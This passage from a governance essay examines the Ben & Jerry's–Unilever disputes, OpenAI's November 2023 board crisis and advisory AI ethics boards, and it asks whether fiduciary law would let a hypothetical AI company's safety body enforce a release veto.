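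Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the whole Israeli business, including rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the trademark. He could now sell in Israel and the occupied territory indefinitely. The board sued Unilever on 5 July, after the transfer had closed, arguing that Unilever had broken the 2000 agreements by taking part of the brand out of the board's control. In August a federal judge refused to block the transfer because the board had not shown irreparable harm.

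The board and Unilever settled in December 2022. As part of the settlement, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose. Her choices needed Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever rejected the first two groups, which supported a boycott of Israel, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

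### A new owner and a second lawsuit

In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments due under the settlement, blocked four attempts to speak about Israel on social media and threatened to dismantle the board. The plaintiffs later added that Unilever had suppressed planned criticism of President Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported the company's activism, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 it also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that received about $5 million a year from the company, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight.

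Unilever had meanwhile decided to leave the ice cream business. In December 2025 it spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A retroactive nine-year term limit removed Mittal and two other directors. Another change required directors to sign Magnum's code of business integrity, and the remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign it. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had gone by late January, and that the two who remained were linked to Magnum and Unilever. The former directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks'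 *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the lawsuit. *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes his main reason, which was that the merger agreement listed all the board's powers, and they "do not include the right to sue" on the company's behalf. Castel acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board. He let the claims about the settlement payments go ahead, along with part of the dispute over how the company chooses the board.

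Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors' experience includes civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may well care about the mission, but they were appointed by the company whose decisions they can block. Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

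The dispute has also become personal, which may make it harder to recruit people to safety bodies. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)). In September Magnum accused her of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

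### What fiduciary law could have changed at Ben & Jerry's

Throughout, the Class I directors had fiduciary duties under Vermont law to act in good faith, with ordinary care, and in what they reasonably believed to be the company's best interests. How much the mission covered was unclear. Fried and Reiter argue that the board had to preserve a "historical" mission concerned with matters such as sustainable farming and hormones in milk, and that its position on Israel was not "nonpartisan", as the company's articles required. But the same sentence of the articles commits the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". The board also had express power over trademark licences. A court applying the proper purpose rule would probably have let the 2021 decision stand.

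Mittal was a trustee of the foundation and also ran a nonprofit that received money from it. A strict no-conflict rule would have kept her out of any decision on that grant, but it would not have affected Zinger's licence.

The duty of care might have made more difference. A well-prepared board would have asked its lawyers how Unilever could respond. If the lawyers had warned that Unilever might give Zinger the business permanently, the directors might have negotiated over what would replace the licence before announcing anything.

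Unilever's promises proved the hardest to enforce. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction against breaches, but under Castel's ruling the Class I directors cannot sue in the company's name, and a chief executive appointed by the parent company is unlikely to sue it. The directors also could not rely on the duties of a controlling stockholder, because those duties mainly protect the other stockholders and Unilever owned all the stock.

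A clause letting the directors sue on the company's behalf and at its expense would therefore have helped them more than a stricter fiduciary duty. Castel interpreted one contract, and his decision does not bind a Delaware court, but it is still a bad sign for Tarnbrook's five members, whose right to sue is uncertain.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much wider powers. They ran a nonprofit that fully controlled the business, and their only obligation appears to have been to its mission of building safe AI for all of humanity. The company had warned investors in writing that they might lose their entire investment and should view it "in the spirit of a donation".

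At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board told Sam Altman in a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, was not on the call. The board removed Brockman as chair, and he left the company the same day. That left four directors: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

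The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Journalists later reported that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, and that Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, heard about the dismissal only moments before the public did.

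Investors and senior managers spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman a new research team that their colleagues could also join.

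On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives the figure as nearly 670 of 700, which is also more than nine in ten. The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Sutskever signed, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and of the four remaining directors only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

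#### What later inquiries found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the evidence with the summary, so outsiders could not check that conclusion.

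During the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune. The verdict was based on the time limit for filing the suit and did not settle whether they were right. Their testimony is consistent with the reason the board gave for firing him in 2023. It is also consistent with a concern about safety, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a release is safe.

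#### A valid power that the board could not use

The directors owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit and its mission, but it was unclear whether those duties allowed them to destroy the company. In principle, a mission to benefit humanity could require a developer to close. But in this case most of the staff were ready to carry on at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them, so directors who thought only of the mission had a good reason to give in.

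If the directors' account is accurate, Altman committed the more important breach, because a chief executive has a duty to give the board the information it needs to supervise the company. The directors' main way of enforcing that duty was to dismiss him, and they could not make the dismissal last. A court could have confirmed that their vote was valid, but courts do not order employees to stay in their jobs.

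Fiduciary law would probably not have changed the result directly, but directors who took the duty of care more seriously might have had a better chance. They could have prepared examples to give the staff and found out beforehand how Microsoft would react, though that would have risked warning Altman.

A safety body that refuses a release needs less cooperation from staff than a board that dismisses a chief executive. Tarnbrook's members would ask the engineers to spend three more months on the model, in the same jobs and under the same managers. But engineers who thought the refusal was foolish could still threaten to join the competitor.

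### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter warn, based on the two cases, that guardians can do too much, harming investors and setting back the mission as the guardians themselves see it. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". The more usual criticism is that guardians do too little and slowly give way to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter point out that a company can tie managers' pay to profit, but nobody has found a way to tie guardians' pay to how much they benefit humanity. Guardians therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and investors cannot replace them if it is poor.

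On their account, Unilever's investors paid heavily for a boycott that left Zinger owning a business he had previously only licensed. OpenAI's investors nearly lost everything, yet Altman stayed, while some of the researchers best known for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competitors. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

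The paper contrasts these companies with Hershey, which is controlled by self-appointed trustees, and Novo Nordisk, which is controlled by a foundation. Neither arrangement has a comparable built-in conflict. Hershey's trust, for example, uses the company's income to support a school, so its trustees want profits much as other investors do.

Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule. Even if each such board had only a 22% chance of ending badly, both would fail about one time in twenty. The cases also became public because they went wrong, while a board that succeeds quietly may leave almost no record. The story of the Waterbury factory, for instance, comes from the board's complaint in its 2022 lawsuit. Neither dispute was about whether to release a product, so they offer little evidence about how a veto like Tarnbrook's would work. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might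 work tolerably well elsewhere, and say they do not know whether OpenAI's are good for society.

The claim that the guardians harmed investors is better supported than the claim that they harmed the mission. Unilever could hand Zinger the Israeli business because the guardians' powers were too narrow, or too hard to enforce, to prevent it. At OpenAI, the mission suffered after others forced the guardians out. Both cases could support an argument for stronger guardians, but also for guardians who understand the limits of their power. It is also uncertain whether the dismissal led the researchers to leave months later.

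#### Letting investors overrule the guardians

Fried and Reiter favour an investor override, like the one over Anthropic's trust, as protection against unreasonable guardians. They expect a large majority of stockholders to use it against such guardians but to hold back when humanity is really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government action. They admit that the override also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

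The expectation about investors seems too hopeful. Outsiders would bear most of the damage from an attack, so Tarnbrook's stockholders could fully believe the safety body's warnings and still gain financially by overruling it.

Fried and Reiter also point out that guardians at one or two companies do limited good if competitors take up the projects they stop. This is an argument for rules that bind every company, such as Fan and Nguyen's proposal that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. A legal requirement would leave careful companies at less of a disadvantage, although the committees could still be weak.

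### Employees and suppliers who own stock

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) identifies a different main threat to a mission. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. If a bidder plans to make a clean company more profitable by polluting, it can offer a high price for the shares. A shareholder may dislike pollution, but her few shares will not decide the takeover, so she accepts the money. Directors who want to keep control then start polluting before a bidder arrives. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift, and their suggested remedies take power away from shareholders.

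OpenAI and Anthropic adopted remedies of this kind, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they overlooked "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits. Superstakeholders want the company to make money as much as any investor does, and unlike most investors, they can cripple it by leaving.

In a sale that closed in February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors had been pulling out of purchases of employee shares, and some considered valuing the stock at zero. Microsoft had a large investment to protect and supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft's servers.

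This is the best reply to Fried and Reiter, because it explains how directors whom no investor could remove lost within five days. An override would give investors another way to restrain guardians who already struggle to resist the staff. The reply is weakest on motive, because many employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because nobody had told them what he had supposedly done. The Harvard argument is openly speculative about what happened.

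Fiduciary law has little to offer here, because employees may generally resign when they like and a supplier may bargain in its own interest, so neither owed OpenAI's board a duty to support its decision. The Harvard article considers paying employees in stock that depends on safety results, as judged by an outside body like Anthropic's trust. But such awards typically pay out after three years, and some of the harm might appear much later. Companies could also issue debt that costs them more if they abandon the mission and use the money to pay employees in cash, though there may be few buyers for that debt.

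A safety body can at least try to persuade the staff. Tarnbrook's engineers think three more months would remove most of the risk, so they may already agree with the members. If the members explained their refusal to everyone who worked on the model, the company would find it harder to turn the staff against them.

### Bodies that could only advise

Some companies have set up outside bodies with no power to block anything. Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank. In 2022, the AI ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a small trial of Taser-armed police drones. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in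 schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Because neither body could make decisions for its company, fiduciary duties would not have enabled its members to stop anything.

The Axon members still had some influence, because their resignations embarrassed the company and they gave up only an advisory role. A veto holder who resigns gives up much more. When the last Class I directors left Ben & Jerry's, they left the board to the parent company's appointees. If all five of Tarnbrook's members resigned, the consent clause would keep the model unreleased, but only until somebody filled three of their seats.
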